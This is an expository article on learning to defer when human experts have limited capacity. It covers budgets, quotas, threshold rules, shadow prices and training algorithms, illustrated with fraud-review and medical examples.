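# Learning to Defer When Experts Have Limited Capacity

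## What deferral is and what limits an expert's workload

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies how a predictive model and human experts can divide a stream of decisions between them. For each case, the system either lets the model decide or defers, passing the case to a human expert who decides instead. The field grew out of older research on classifiers that may decline to answer, and its usual examples are fraud detection, medical imaging and content moderation. Much of its theory assumes that an expert can accept any number of cases. But experts have limited time, and a rule that ignores this can defer far more cases than a team can handle.

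Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications for new accounts in a day and must accept or refuse each one. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) uses a public data set in its experiments of one million synthetic applications, generated from real ones, of which 1.1 per cent are fraudulent. At that rate, about eleven of the bank's 1,000 applications would be fraudulent. The bank has a model that estimates the probability of fraud from the details on the form, and a team of analysts that can review 100 applications a day. Many fraud teams can review only a smaller share. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives 5 per cent as an example of the share of online purchases that analysts see.

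In this literature, an expert is any person who can take over a decision, whether or not that person is more accurate than the model. The triage policy, which some papers call a rejector, is the rule that chooses between the expert and the model. The policy $\pi(x)$ equals 1 when a case with features $x$ goes to a human and 0 when the model decides. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides alone, so a bank that fills all 100 places has a coverage of 90 per cent.

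What the bank wants to keep low is the harm from all 1,000 decisions, whoever makes them. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, write this system loss as

$$L(\pi, m) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\pi(x))\,\ell(m(x), y) + \pi(x)\,\ell(h, y)\big]$$

where $m(x)$ is the model's decision, $h$ the expert's, $y$ the correct answer, $\ell$ a measure of how bad a decision is, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over cases. For any one case only one of the two terms survives. If the model misjudges 18 of the 900 applications it keeps and the analysts misjudge 4 of their 100, the day's loss is 22 errors in 1,000, or 0.022. Whatever the model would have answered on the other 100 has no effect on the total. The measure $\ell$ need not treat all errors alike, and a bank will usually set a higher error cost on a missed fraud than on an honest customer turned away.

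The average also covers the expert's possible answers, because experts disagree. If three analysts in ten would wrongly accept an application, its expected loss is 0.3 if an analyst decides it, but replacing the team with its majority answer would make the calculated loss zero. Okati and colleagues prove, for squared loss, that this kind of shortcut biases the estimate of the system loss.

Deferral can reduce errors even when the model is more accurate than the expert on average. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) examined photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Doctors had an error rate of roughly 5.5 per cent and an algorithm alone had 4 per cent, but the best division of the images between them reduced the rate to about 3.5 per cent. The algorithm made no errors on about 40 per cent of the images,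 but erred far more often than usual on a small set. Giving the easy images to the algorithm also freed doctors' time, so that more than one doctor could look at a hard image.

### Rejection learning and learning to defer

The older way to choose cases for human review depends only on the model. C. K. Chow set out the theory in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition systems that may refuse to classify an input. Each refusal carries a fixed penalty. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates the best rule, which is to refuse whenever the expected loss of the model's best answer exceeds that penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works the rule out for two classes. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a refusal, the system answers "fraud"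 when the probability of fraud is above 0.8, answers "legitimate" when it is below 0.2, and refuses anything in between. This is called rejection learning, and it becomes a simple form of deferral when a person takes the refused cases.

Its weakness is that the fixed charge stands in for whatever happens next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the name "learning to defer" for a method that puts the expert's own loss in that place. For a single case the two objectives are

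$$\text{rejection: } (1-\pi)\,\ell_{\text{model}} + \pi\, c \qquad\qquad \text{deferral: } (1-\pi)\,\ell_{\text{model}} + \pi\,(\ell_{\text{expert}} + c')$$

where $c$ is the charge for a refusal and $c'$ is a deferral cost, which may be zero. If the expert's loss is the same number $\alpha$ on every case, the deferral objective turns into the rejection objective with $c = \alpha + c'$. Rejection learning is therefore the special case of an expert who is equally reliable everywhere.

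Whether a model should defer depends on how well the expert would handle the case, as well as on the model's own confidence. Madras and colleagues imagine a model for detecting melanoma that performs badly on tumours without pigment, working beside a doctor who is even worse at them. Deferring based on confidence alone would send those patients to the doctor, and the system would make more mistakes. A doctor may also be worth consulting when the model is fairly confident, because the doctor can order tests or draw on knowledge that the model lacks.

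Suppose the bank's analysts can take one more application and two are waiting. On the first, the model has a 45 per cent chance of being wrong and the analysts have a 40 per cent chance; on the second, the chances are 20 and 3 per cent. Rejection learning sends the analysts the first, because the model is less sure of it, and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.05. Sending the second would lower it by 0.17. The better choice is the application with the larger error gap, which is the model's expected loss on a case minus the expert's. If the analysts could take both, the order would not matter, so the case for modelling the expert is in this respect stronger when capacity is short.

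Learning to defer requires data for estimating where the experts go wrong, and standard methods need an expert's decision on every training case. Leitão and colleagues point out that a working fraud team cannot supply this, because its analysts have reviewed only the applications for which an earlier model's prediction was uncertain, and those are not a random sample.

### The trouble with an expert who is better at everything

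Given good estimates and no limit on workload, the best policy sends each case to whichever decision-maker, human or machine, is most likely to get it right. Alves and colleagues observe that if one senior analyst is more accurate than the model and all her colleagues on every kind of application, this policy sends her everything. At the bank, that means 1,000 files a day. Leitão and colleagues say she should instead take the hardest cases, which others would be most likely to get wrong. A rule that considers each application separately can't select those cases for her, because whether she should take one depends on which others are waiting.

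Milder versions of the problem are common. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, note that training tends to favour the most accurate experts and leave others idle. They consider this unfair in a field like radiology, where pay is fixed and more skilled doctors would do extra work for the same money. They also consider it dangerous, and cite a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when the average was about 50. One example cannot show how fast accuracy falls with workload, but it does show why it isn't safe to assume that a policy can send an expert any number of cases.

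A higher deferral cost sends fewer cases to people, but it does not fix the number they receive. The same cost that results in 100 deferrals on an ordinary day may result in 160 when many unusual applications come in.

### The forms a limit can take

The simplest remedy is to limit the average share of cases that go to people. Okati and colleagues require $\mathbb{E}[\pi(x)] \le b$, where the budget $b$ is the largest share allowed; for the bank, $b = 0.1$. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) reports that Chow considered a bounded rate of refusal in 1957. It recommends this form when nobody can assign a penalty to a refusal and the bottleneck is how fast people process the refused cases. For rejection learning, the choice between a penalty and a budget matters little in theory. Franc and colleagues prove that both lead to a cut-off on the model's expected loss and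 differ only in where the cut-off lies. A budget with human experts has a similar solution, a threshold on the error gap.

However, limiting the average number of deferrals does not limit the number on any given day. If each application independently has a one-in-ten chance of deferral, the daily number will exceed 100 on nearly half of all days and 115 on about one day in twenty. When there are more deferrals than the experts can handle, either someone works late or the model decides some of the cases.

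Alves and colleagues therefore count cases per expert and per batch, where a batch is whatever arrives in one working period. Their capacity matrix $H$ has a row for each batch and a column for each expert, and each entry is the number of cases that expert can take in that batch. For three analysts at the bank, Monday's row might be 40, 35, 25. If the first analyst is on leave on Tuesday, that row is 0, 35, 25, and the team's capacity falls from 100 to 60, a drop that a monthly average would hide. The matrix can also record experts joining and leaving, which *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lists as normal in practice, for example when clinicians are available only during their shifts.

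Raghu and colleagues limit total effort instead of the number of cases, so cases can take different amounts of work. A planner has $B$ units of effort and may give several to one case, either as more time or as more reviewers. The bank could then use its 100 places for 100 single reviews, or for 50 cases reviewed by two analysts each.

Another approach fixes the long-run share of tasks each decision-maker receives. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026), every agent $a$, human or machine, has a target share $\alpha_a$, and the shares add up to one. The paper's example is a hospital whose policy gives 90 per cent of tasks to a model and 10 per cent to a human expert. Wu, Kher and Smyth distinguish this from a spending limit, which would let the hospital give all the work to an agent that was both cheap and accurate. Target shares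 rule this out because every agent must meet its own. The targets hold over time rather than day by day, so they allow for busy Mondays, as an average budget does.

In many workplaces nothing stops a team from accepting a 101st case. The case just waits. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model the expert side as a queue, in which the backlog $B_t$ changes from one round to the next by

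$$B_{t+1} = \max\{0,\; B_t + A_t - C_t\}$$

with $A_t$ equal to 1 if the system defers the current case and $C_t$ the number of cases that the experts can finish in that round. If the bank's analysts clear 100 files a day and the policy sends them 130 on Monday, 30 are still there on Tuesday morning. Every waiting case adds a holding cost in each round. The true price of a deferral thus depends on how long the queue already is, and an application worth sending on a quiet morning may not be worth sending that afternoon. The queue in this model also has a maximum length, and once it is full the system cannot defer at all.

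Workload limits can include a minimum. Nguyen and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum share of cases for each expert, so that nobody is overloaded or idle. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, do the same for one person's workload over a session. There can be practical reasons for a minimum. Wu and colleagues mention safety and employee satisfaction as reasons not to leave everything to a machine, and experts who keep receiving cases also keep providing evidence of how good they are.

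All of these limits restrict work once the system is in use. The "budgeted deferral" in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how many expert answers a developer buys to train the system.

### Upper limits and quotas

Whether a workload figure is an upper limit or a quota can change the best policy. Suppose the analysts are likely to do better than the model on only 60 of today's 1,000 applications. With an upper limit of 100, the bank defers those 60 and leaves the other 40 places unused. With a quota of 100, it must also defer 40 applications on which the model would have done at least as well. If a human decision raises the chance of error on each of those 40 by five percentage points, the quota causes an average of two extra mistakes a day.

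The distinction hardly arises in rejection learning with a bounded rejection rate. Franc and colleagues score only the cases the classifier keeps, and rejecting the riskiest of those never raises the average loss on the rest, so there is no reason to reject fewer cases than the limit allows. When the human's errors also count, it may be better to defer less often than the limit permits.

Published methods differ on this point, sometimes with little comment. Okati and colleagues use an upper limit. Wu and colleagues require each share to equal its target, which makes it a quota. Their hospital would have to give 10 per cent of its tasks to the human even if the model were better at every one, and would do best to choose the tasks where the model's advantage is smallest. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) trains towards a target share of decisions made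 by AI alone. Zhang and colleagues set a floor and a ceiling, but to reach a coverage of about 40 per cent they keep the human share between 0.55 and 0.65, a band narrow enough to behave much like a quota.

Alves and colleagues state their constraint as an equality and add that an inequality could replace it. In their experiments, they gave nine simulated analysts and the model roughly equal numbers of cases, although the model could have handled any number, to test whether the system had learned every analyst's habits. This design is reasonable for comparing methods, but it is a poor guide to what a bank would gain if it could give analysts fewer cases than they have time to review.

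### Where the limit belongs

Researchers disagree most about when to impose the workload limit. Okati and colleagues impose it during training, so that training can focus on the cases the model will keep. Nguyen and colleagues also constrain training, and object to the common alternative of training first and adjusting a threshold afterwards. They argue that deferring an exact share of cases this way would require ranking all the incoming cases before deciding any of them. Supporters of setting the limit after training can reply that a threshold is easy to adjust when staffing changes, while retraining a model takes time.

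Alves and colleagues take neither position. They estimate everyone's chance of being right without considering capacity, then assign each batch as a whole under that day's matrix. They warn that a model that has specialised in the easier cases will still face the hard ones when the analysts are absent. Saketos and colleagues find even a daily plan incomplete, because the backlog changes with every deferral. They decide case by case, accounting for the limit in each decision as the queue grows and shrinks. Much of the dispute is about how early the bank can know how many cases its analysts will take, and how much that number changes afterwards.

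## The best policy when only some cases can go to humans

Researchers disagree about where to impose the limit, but they largely agree on the ideal policy. If a bank knew how likely its model and its analysts were to err on each application, it could work out which applications to defer with a short calculation. The methods differ in how they approximate that answer when the error rates are uncertain and capacity keeps changing.

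### The budgeted triage problem

Okati and colleagues consider one model and one pool of experts. They look for the policy $\pi$ and the model $m$ that together minimise the system loss $L(\pi, m)$ subject to the budget $\mathbb{E}[\pi(x)] \le b$. The best policy has the same form for every model, so it is easiest to find with the model held fixed. Their training algorithm builds on that solution.

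Write $g(x)$ for the error gap, model loss minus expert loss. The system loss then becomes

$$L(\pi, m) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(m(x), y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(x)\, g(x)\big]$$

The first term is the loss if the model decided every case, and no triage policy can change it. The second term is how much deferral reduces that loss. The best policy therefore chooses the deferred cases to maximize the sum of their gaps.

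Suppose a policy defers an application with a gap of 0.05 while the model keeps one with a gap of 0.18. Swapping them leaves the number of deferrals unchanged and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.13. An optimal policy leaves no such swap to make, so it must defer the cases with gaps above some threshold and leave those below it to the model.

To find it, imagine charging the policy an amount $\tau \ge 0$ for each deferral. For every policy that stays within the budget,

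$$\mathbb{E}[\pi g] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\pi (g - \tau)] + \tau b \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\max(g - \tau, 0)] + \tau b$$

The first inequality holds because the policy defers at most a share $b$ of cases, so its charges come to at most $\tau b$. The second holds because, once there is a charge, the best anyone can do on a single case is to defer it if $g$ exceeds $\tau$ and keep it otherwise. The right-hand side is thus a ceiling on the savings of any policy, and the most informative ceiling is the lowest one. Theorem 3 of Okati and colleagues uses the charge that produces it as the threshold:

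$$\pi^*(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(x) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad t = \arg\min_{\tau \ge 0}\; \big\{\tau b + \mathbb{E}[\max(g(x) - \tau, 0)]\big\}$$

A small increase in $\tau$ raises the first part of the expression at rate $b$ and lowers the second at a rate equal to the share of cases with gaps above $\tau$. The two rates are equal when that share is $b$. For the bank with 100 places and 1,000 applications, $\tau$ falls just below the hundredth-largest gap.

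If the analysts would do better than the model on only 60 applications, the two rates never balance. Even with no charge, fewer than 100 gaps exceed the threshold. Any positive charge would therefore only raise the ceiling, so $t$ is zero. The threshold is never below zero because, under an upper limit on deferrals, the bank never has to defer a case that its model would handle better.

The theorem holds for any measure of loss, including one that penalises a machine's mistake more than a person's. Raghu and colleagues multiply the algorithm's loss by a factor $\lambda$, which changes the gap to $\lambda$ times the model's loss, minus the expert's. Raising $\lambda$ changes nothing on the many retinal images that their algorithm read without error, so even a large $\lambda$ does not favour sending everything to people.

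### Six cases, two places

Suppose six applications arrive and the bank knows the chance that its model, or an analyst, would get each one wrong.

| Case | Model error | Expert error | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

If the model decides all six cases, the expected number of errors is 1.40. If only two can be deferred, the best policy defers B and C, which have the largest gaps, and reduces the expected number of errors to 0.97. Any threshold from 0.05 up to just under 0.18 selects the same pair.

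Rejection learning would rank the cases by the model's uncertainty and defer A and B, leaving 1.13 expected errors. That is better than choosing two cases at random, which leaves 1.24 on average, but it achieves less than two-thirds of the possible reduction. It falls short because case A, the hardest for the model, is almost as hard for the analysts, so reviewing it prevents only 0.02 errors.

Raghu and colleagues found the same ordering of methods with real doctors' grades. Doctors had a lower chance of error than the algorithm on only about 5 per cent of the images. Ranking images by the algorithm's uncertainty, which needs no extra computation, still gave better results than either the algorithm or the doctors alone. Results improved further when they trained two more networks, one to predict the doctors' errors and one to predict the algorithm's, and ranked images by the difference.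 Ranking by the true difference, which nobody would know in practice, did much better than both methods. Much of the theoretical policy's benefit therefore depends on estimating this difference well.

### What one more place is worth

The table below shows how the comparison changes as the bank adds places. The second column gives the expected errors under the best policy, and the third gives the errors prevented by the last place added. The fourth shows the result of ranking cases by model uncertainty and filling every place.

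| Places | Best policy | Saved by last place | Ranking by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | – | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.25 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.93 |

The best policy leaves the sixth place empty because the model is more reliable than the analysts on case F. If the bank had to fill all six places, it would also defer F, and the total would rise to 0.93.

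A method that ranks by uncertainty can end up with such a quota by accident. Okati and colleagues compare their algorithm with one that always fills the budget because it has no estimate of the experts' errors with which to decide when to stop. Given six places, it would defer all six cases. Another comparison method uses a single average accuracy for all expert decisions and stops deferring once the model's confidence exceeds it. The analysts' average error here is 0.155, which is an accuracy of 0.845, so this method would defer A to D and stop at E, where the model's confidence is 0.90. It would avoid the harm of deferring F but miss the small benefit of deferring E.

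The shadow price of capacity is the amount by which one more review place reduces expected errors when the bank uses its places as well as possible. In a large stream of cases it equals the threshold $t$, because the next application to be reviewed is the one just below the cut-off. A manager can use it to value staff time. If $t$ is 0.03 and an average error costs the bank 1,000 dollars, another review is worth up to 30 dollars. If the threshold is zero, extra capacity would not reduce errors further.

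Each extra place saves no more than the one before, because the bank uses the earlier places on cases with larger gaps. The formula for the threshold also shows this. For any fixed $\tau$, the ceiling $\tau b + \mathbb{E}[\max(g - \tau, 0)]$ is a straight line in $b$. The best possible saving at each $b$ is the lowest value among these lines, so its slope never increases as $b$ grows.

Losing a place therefore adds the most errors when capacity is already small. On these cases, going from five places to four adds 0.02 errors, while going from one to none adds 0.25. For the same reason, uneven capacity leads to more errors than steady capacity. If the same six cases came in every day, two places a day would prevent 0.43 errors daily. Alternating between one place and three would prevent only 0.365 on average, with the same number of reviews. Measured capacity curves may not be this smooth.

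Diminishing value also depends on ranking cases by the gap. Under the uncertainty ranking, the first place saves 0.02 errors and the second saves 0.25. A bank that tried human review with one place and that ranking would see almost no benefit, and might wrongly conclude that a second analyst was not worth paying for. The two rankings differ most when places are few, and by the fourth place both have saved the same total number of errors.

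### When cases tie

With four places, the threshold rule cannot fill the capacity exactly, because A and E both have a gap of 0.02 and only one of them fits. The formula gives $t = 0.02$. Deferring only the cases with gaps strictly above $t$ selects B, C and D and leaves one place unused, while deferring every case at or above $t$ would take five places.

Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, give an extreme version. Suppose an expert is always right and a model can only guess between two answers, so every case has a gap of one half. The formula then sets the threshold at one half for any budget between zero and one. The rule defers only cases whose gap is above the threshold, so it defers none and the error rate stays at 50 per cent. Deferring a random tenth of the cases would reduce it to 45 per cent.

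Their remedy is to randomise at the threshold. Cases above it go to the expert, cases below it stay with the model, and cases exactly on it go to the expert with whatever probability uses up the budget. In the six-case example, the bank could toss a coin between A and E. Franc and colleagues reach the same kind of rule for rejection learning. They also show that it applies when the designer instead fixes the highest tolerable error rate on the cases the classifier handles, then has it handle as many as possible.

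Without randomisation, the best policy can be hard to compute. Suppose the bank has 100 places and its policy must treat all applications of one type alike. One type has 60 applications with a gap of 0.30, and two others have 50 applications each with a gap of 0.28. Taking the type with the largest gap first avoids 18 errors but leaves only 40 places, too few for either of the other types. Taking the other two types instead avoids 28. If the policy could split a type, taking all 60 of the first and 40 of the second would avoid 29.2. Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best policy that splits no type is NP-hard in general, by showing that it contains the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit in a limited space.

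A bank will rarely face this difficulty so severely, because few applications are exactly alike. Charusaie and Samadi also prove that, in a data set of $n$ distinct cases, ranking by the difference in losses gives the best policy that does not randomise. Its average loss is at most $1/n$ above that of the best randomised policy, which means at most one extra error in 1,000 applications.

### Several experts and their prices

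The same reasoning solves the problem of the senior analyst who is better than everyone else at everything. Wu and colleagues write $\mu_a(x)$ for the expected reward when agent $a$, human or machine, takes a case with features $x$; if the reward is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, this is the agent's chance of being right. When every agent must receive its target share $\alpha_a$, their Theorem 4 gives the best assignment as

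$$\phi^*(x) = \arg\max_a \{\mu_a(x) - \lambda_a\}$$

where $\lambda_a$ is the shadow price of agent $a$'s time. The proof again charges for capacity. Once each agent has a price, what happens to one case no longer affects any other, so each case can go to the agent with the highest reward after the charge. The right prices are those at which every agent receives exactly its share.

Suppose the penalty for assigning a case is 0 for the bank's model, 0.05 for a junior analyst and 0.15 for a senior one. On one application, their chances of being right are 0.70, 0.88 and 0.95. Subtracting the penalties leaves 0.70, 0.83 and 0.80, so the junior analyst gets the case. On another, the chances are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.92, which leaves 0.60, 0.65 and 0.77, so the senior analyst gets it. She is the most accurate on both, but the policy saves her time for the case where replacing her would reduce accuracy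 more. If too many cases still reached her, the bank would raise her penalty until the number fell to her share.

Only the differences between prices matter, since adding the same amount to all of them changes no assignment. With two agents, the rule becomes a threshold on the first agent's advantage, $\Delta(x) = \mu_1(x) - \mu_2(x)$. By Proposition 5 in Wu and colleagues' paper, the first agent should take its share $\alpha$ from the cases where this advantage is largest. If the reward is accuracy and the first agent is the human expert, $\Delta(x)$ is the error gap, and the policy is the one in Theorem 3 except that the threshold can be negative, because the shares are quotas. The bank would defer case F only if the threshold fell below −0.05, which would mean giving humans some cases that the model is more likely to get right. If the shares were upper limits on human work and the model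 could take any number of cases, no person would have a price below the model's, and anyone with time to spare would have the same price as the model.

Proposition 6 states when capacity is enough to exploit every difference between two agents. Let $p_1$ be the share of cases on which the first agent is better and $p_2$ the share on which the second is better. Each case can go to the better agent if

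$$p_1 \le \alpha \le 1 - p_2$$

Suppose doctors are better on 30 per cent of a hospital's images, a model is better on 50 per cent and they are equally good on the rest. Any human share from 30 to 50 per cent is then ideal. A smaller share leaves the model with some images that doctors would read better, and a larger one gives doctors some that the model would read better. The range is as wide as the share of ties. If there are no ties, a quota has to match $p_1$ exactly, while an upper limit only has to be at least that large. For the six applications, the ideal human share is five-sixths.

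Within the range, Wu and colleagues calculate the improvement over assigning cases at random in the same proportions:

$$(1-\alpha)\,p_1\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid \Delta > 0] \;+\; \alpha\, p_2\,\mathbb{E}[-\Delta \mid \Delta < 0]$$

Random assignment sends a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the first agent's best cases to the second agent, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the second agent's best cases to the first. The formula adds up the loss from these misplacements. With five random deferrals, the six applications would produce 1.01 errors on average, compared with 0.88 under the best policy. The benefit over random assignment depends on both how many cases the agents differ on and how large those differences are.

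Overall accuracy does not show these differences. In an example from Wu and colleagues, two older language models answered multiple-choice questions. LLaMA-13B was right on 47 per cent and Cohere Small on 32 per cent, but Cohere Small did better on college chemistry. When each agent is better in some area, dividing the work suitably between them beats using either one alone.

Proposition 7 applies when one agent is at least as good as the other on every case. That agent should take the cases where its lead is greatest. As its share grows, the team's performance approaches what that agent would achieve alone, which is the best the team can do. If doctors are strictly better than the model on every image, giving them more time keeps improving the team's performance until they read all of them. Under an upper limit on deferral, the best policy defers nothing if the model is better on every image.

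### Fees, queues and shadow prices

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) makes the same comparison without a budget. It studies experts who charge for each consultation, and asking one lowers the expected cost when the expected reduction in loss is larger than the fee. A fee equal to the shadow price would select the same cases as the budget, apart from ties. But if half the analysts were ill, the shadow price of the remaining analysts' time would rise, while a fee may stay the same.

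In *Queue & AI* (2026), the level of risk at which an AI-written draft deserves checking depends on how busy the reviewers are. Each minute spent checking one draft delays the tasks waiting behind it, and the total delay is small when reviewers have time to spare and large when the queue is long. The risk threshold rises with this delay, and falls when an undetected error would do more harm or when review is better at catching errors. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* gives a similar rule for a live queue, with a threshold that depends on the time and the current backlog.

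### What the theory assumes

All these results treat the error rates as known. In practice the bank has only estimates, and some mistakes in them do much more harm than others. Putting two cases in the wrong order loses the difference between their true gaps. Confusing A with E loses nothing, but if the bank has one place and badly overestimates how well its analysts handle A, it may defer A instead of B and lose 0.23. The predicted benefit of deferring is also likely to be too high, even if the estimates are right on average, because picking the largest estimated gaps tends to pick cases where the estimate is too large.

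Charusaie and Samadi prove bounds on how far estimation errors can push the policy over budget and increase its loss. If a developer chooses the threshold using $n$ validation cases, the share of new cases deferred will, with high probability, exceed the budget by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. Quadrupling $n$ roughly halves this margin. Their bound on the extra loss also contains terms for errors in the estimated probabilities, such as how likely the expert is to be wrong. These terms shrink only if the estimates improve, so choosing the threshold with more validation cases does not reduce them.

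The theory of Okati and colleagues, like that of Wu and colleagues, also assumes that an expert's accuracy on a case does not depend on how many other cases the expert has taken. Suppose instead that each additional case raises an analyst's chance of error by 0.02 on every case that analyst handles. If one analyst does all the reviewing, deferring two cases now leaves 1.01 expected errors and deferring three leaves 1.04. The best number to defer falls from five to two, and a bank that still deferred five would expect 1.28 errors. The third case still has a positive gap, but reviewing it makes the analyst less accurate on the other two, and a threshold on individual gaps does not account for that effect.

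Raghu and colleagues allow workload to affect accuracy in one way, which works in the opposite direction. The doctors' total effort is fixed, so when the algorithm takes more images, the doctors can spend more effort on each remaining one. The doctors' expected error, which is part of the triage score, therefore depends on the share of images automated, and changing that share can change the ranking. The bank would then have to recalculate the gaps for each level of capacity instead of moving a cut-off along one fixed list.

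Finally, the limits in both Okati and colleagues' theorem and Wu and colleagues' theorem hold only on average, so the number of cases above the threshold varies from day to day. The bank could keep to exactly 100 reviews by waiting for the whole day's applications and deferring the 100 with the largest gaps. If it has to decide as applications arrive, it may use its last review on one with a gap of 0.05 and have none left for one with a gap of 0.25 that arrives an hour later.

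## Building the limit into training

The threshold rule leaves the model unchanged, but a developer can also change the model. A model that defers to human analysts will never decide some of the cases in its training data, yet ordinary training counts errors on those cases as heavily as any others. If the model is too simple to fit everything, or has too little data, improving its accuracy on the cases that analysts will take makes it less accurate on the cases it will decide alone.

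Suppose a hospital uses a crude model that predicts the same length of stay for every patient. Of ten patients, eight stay for 10 days and two stay for 20. With squared error as the loss, the best single prediction is the mean, 12 days, and the total loss is 160. A doctor whose predictions are always off by one day has time for two patients. The two long stays have the largest error gaps, and deferring them cuts the total loss to 34. But the model's prediction is still two days too long for the eight patients it handles. Retraining it on those eight alone changes the prediction to 10 days and cuts the total loss to 2.

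Okati and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Proposition 4. Each training case pulls the model's parameters in a direction and with a strength given by the gradient of its loss. Ordinary training stops where the pulls cancel. In the hospital, each short stay pulls the figure of 12 down with strength 4 and each long stay pulls it up with strength 16, so eight short stays balance two long ones. When the doctor takes the long stays, the eight short stays still pull the figure down, but no upward pull balances them.

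Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the best model for full automation, and let $V$ be the set of cases that the best triage policy would defer from that model under the budget. If

$$\int_{V} \mathbb{E}_{y|x}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(m_\theta(x), y)\big]_{\theta=\theta_0}\, dP \neq 0$$

then another model of the same type, with its own best triage policy, has a strictly lower system loss at the same budget. In words, the model is suboptimal whenever the deferred cases were exerting any net pull on it. That will usually be true, though the proposition does not say how much there is to gain.

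The pull disappears if the model can fit the deferred cases without fitting the others worse, for instance if the hospital's model could give long-stay patients a separate figure. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that when the classifier can take any form, the best one for a human-machine team is also the best one for working alone. The case for accounting for the limit during training therefore depends on the model being constrained, either by its form or by a shortage of data.

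Mozannar and Sontag also construct an example where the constraint matters a lot. The data contain two groups, and the classifier can only separate the two answers with a straight line. A line works well in the smaller group but not in the larger one, which the expert classifies perfectly. A classifier trained on everyone is likely to do poorly on both. One trained together with the triage policy can concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. But the expert then handles at least half of all cases, so a bank that can review only one application in ten could not use this solution. With a small budget, the model keeps nearly every case, so specialising helps only if the few deferred cases would otherwise distort it badly.

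### Training on the cases the model will keep

The best triage policy depends on the model, and the best model depends on which cases the policy leaves to it. Okati and colleagues handle this circularity by alternating between the two. For a bank with a budget of 10 per cent that trains on batches of 100 past applications, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a model and a policy that defers nothing.
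2. For each application in a batch, subtract the loss of the analysts' recorded decision from the loss of the model's current decision.
3. Rank the applications by this difference and set aside the ten with the largest positive values. If only six are positive, set aside six.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the applications that remain.
5. Repeat with new batches, ranking afresh each time because the model's losses have changed.
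6. When the model is finished, mark each training case as one to defer or one to keep, and train a second network to predict that mark from the application's features.

Step 3 makes the budget an upper limit rather than a quota, since the model keeps every case on which its loss is lower than the analysts'. Step 6 is necessary because a new application arrives without its correct answer or an analyst's decision, so nobody can calculate its gap directly. Okati and colleagues report that the second network approximates the ideal policy well in their experiments. But the network learns only to imitate the marks, and nothing in its training enforces the budget. If it wrongly marks some cases near the threshold for deferral, the bank's analysts will receive more than 10 per cent.

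Each round of the algorithm has two steps, and neither can raise the system loss. The first holds the policy fixed and adjusts the model, which lowers the loss on the cases the model keeps if the adjustment is small enough. The second switches to the best policy for the new model. Okati and colleagues prove that the loss falls at every round if its curvature never exceeds some constant $\Lambda$ and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, stays below $1/\Lambda$.

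Steady improvement could still end at a poor solution. Their Theorem 7 limits how poor, under stronger conditions. The loss must be convex in the parameters, with curvature between $\Lambda_{\min} > 0$ and $\Lambda_{\max}$, and must change at a rate of at most $H$ as the parameters change. Each round must also find the best model for the current policy instead of just taking a step towards it. The final system loss then exceeds the best possible by at most

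$$\frac{4H^2\Lambda_{\max}}{\Lambda_{\min}^2\,(1-b)^2}$$

This margin does not shrink with more rounds of training. It also grows with the budget. The factor $1/(1-b)^2$ is about 1.2 when experts may take a tenth of cases, 4 when they may take half and 100 when they may take nine-tenths, so the guarantee is tightest for teams with little capacity. Modern neural networks do not have convex losses, and for them Okati and colleagues guarantee only a local minimum of the training loss, a point that no small change would improve.

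The algorithm also needs good information about the experts' errors. When analysts disagree about an application, a single recorded decision gives a loss of 0 or 1 rather than the analysts' average loss. If the algorithm ranks cases by single decisions, it defers some cases only because one analyst happened to be right. With several decisions per case, the developer can average the losses.

### Choosing the model and the policy exactly

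Before this algorithm, Abir De and co-workers chose cases for the human by selecting a subset of the training data, first for ridge regression in 2020 and then for support vector machines in 2021. According to Okati and colleagues, De's group did this by maximising an approximately submodular function, in which each added case tends to contribute less than the one before. A developer can optimise such functions reasonably well by repeatedly adding the most useful case. Mozannar and Sontag note that the 2020 method was feasible only for small data sets, and that it sent new cases to the human or the machine according to which training cases they most resembled.

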